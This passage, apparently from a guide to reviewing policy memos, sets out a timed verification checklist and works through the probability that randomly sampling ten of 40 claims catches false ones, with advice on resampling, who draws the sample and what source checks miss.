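| 0–3 | Confirm that this is the final version. Pick a paragraph and check that the numbered list includes all its factual claims. Draw ten random numbers from 1 to 40. | A claim is missing from the list |
| 3–6 | Open the source for the claim on which the recommendation most depends. Copy the sentence or figure that supports it. | The source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim |
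| 6–10 | Search outside the draft for evidence against the recommendation. | The draft ignores an important finding |
| 10–30 | Do the same source check for the ten random claims, at two minutes each. | Any of the ten fails, or the passage isn't where the drafter said |

The most important claim comes early in case something interrupts the review. The random checks come last because it is easy to calculate what the approver loses by doing fewer of them.

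Checking ten claims leaves 30 unchecked. If four of the 40 are false, the sample misses them only if all four are among those 30. The chance of this is 30/40 for the first false claim, 29/39 for the next if the first is there, and so on:

Chance of missing all four = 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

The sample therefore includes at least one false claim about 70 percent of the time. If only one claim is false, the chance is 10/40, or 25 percent. The table gives the chance for other cases.

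| False claims among the 40 | 5 checked | 10 checked | 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 44% | 76% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 69% | 92% | 99.8% |

Checking ten of the memo's 40 claims is a reasonable test for a memo with many false claims, but it would probably miss a single one. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a single false claim, the approver would have to check 38. A clean sample doesn't rule out many errors either, since a memo with nine false claims would still pass about one time in 20.

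These figures assume that the approver recognises every false claim after opening its source. If the approver recognises only four out of five, the chance of catching at least one of four false claims falls from 70 to 60 percent. In the emissions experiment, people recognised only 31 percent of figures that broke the rules on what counts, and at that rate the chance would be 28 percent. For technical claims, finding a delegate who understands the subject may therefore help more than checking extra sources.

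### Why one failure returns the whole draft

If a memo contains 40 claims, four of them false, a random sample of ten will include one false claim on average. An approver who has only the false claims in the sample corrected therefore leaves an average of three in the memo. If the approver instead sends the draft back for a check of all 40 claims whenever the sample includes a false one, 70 percent of such memos get a full check. Assuming that the full check finds every false claim, the average number left falls to 1.2.

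The rule also gives the drafter a reason to check the claims beforehand. A full check takes 80 minutes at two minutes per claim, and a drafter who expects the approver to correct any errors has little reason to spend that time. The drafter might spend it if they expect the approver to return the draft instead.

The rule would return a quarter of memos that have a single false claim, which is arguably too harsh if the claim is trivial. The organisation can reduce this problem by deciding in advance that spelling mistakes and harmless rounding don't count as failures. The approver shouldn't make this decision on the day, because a deadline gives them a strong reason to call any error trivial.

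The approver needs to draw a new sample when the draft comes back. Otherwise the drafter could pass by correcting only the ten claims from the first sample. Even new samples offer limited protection if the drafter changes nothing, because a memo with four false claims has a 30 percent chance of passing each time and about a 66 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The drafter should therefore return the memo with a supporting sentence copied out for every claim.

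### Who chooses the sample

The calculation holds only if every claim has the same chance of selection. A drafter who chooses the ten claims can pick ones already checked, and the approver will then find nothing wrong however many of the other 30 are false. Even an honest drafter may try to save the approver time by choosing claims with short, freely available sources, which are probably the claims that were easiest to get right.

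The approver or a delegate should therefore draw the numbers, and only after the draft is final. A delegate who reports to the drafter might hesitate to fail the memo. The organisation should also record who opened the sources, because in the California case the lawyer and the paralegal each left the checking to the other.

Random numbers don't help catch claims that the drafter left off the list, so the approver first compares one paragraph with the list. This would expose a list that leaves out many claims, but would probably miss a single omission.

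An organisation could test the procedure by occasionally planting false claims in a memo and removing them before anyone uses the memo. It would have to record whether each planted claim was in the approver's sample. If it plants one claim, three quarters of approvers will never open the source, so their failure to find the claim doesn't show how carefully they check.

### What sampling misses

A sample can include only claims that are in the draft. Suppose a memo recommends a subsidy for heat pumps and cites three successful schemes, but leaves out a fourth that failed. All 40 claims in the memo could be true, and checking every one wouldn't reveal the omission. The four-minute search might reveal it if the failed scheme is well known. An approver who suspects that something is missing should ask a specialist rather than search for longer.

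Source checks also don't test the reasoning. The three schemes may have succeeded in countries with much cheaper electricity, in which case their success is weak evidence that the subsidy would work here. To find this weakness, someone has to ask what would make the recommendation fail, as in a premortem, and know enough about heat pumps to think of electricity prices.
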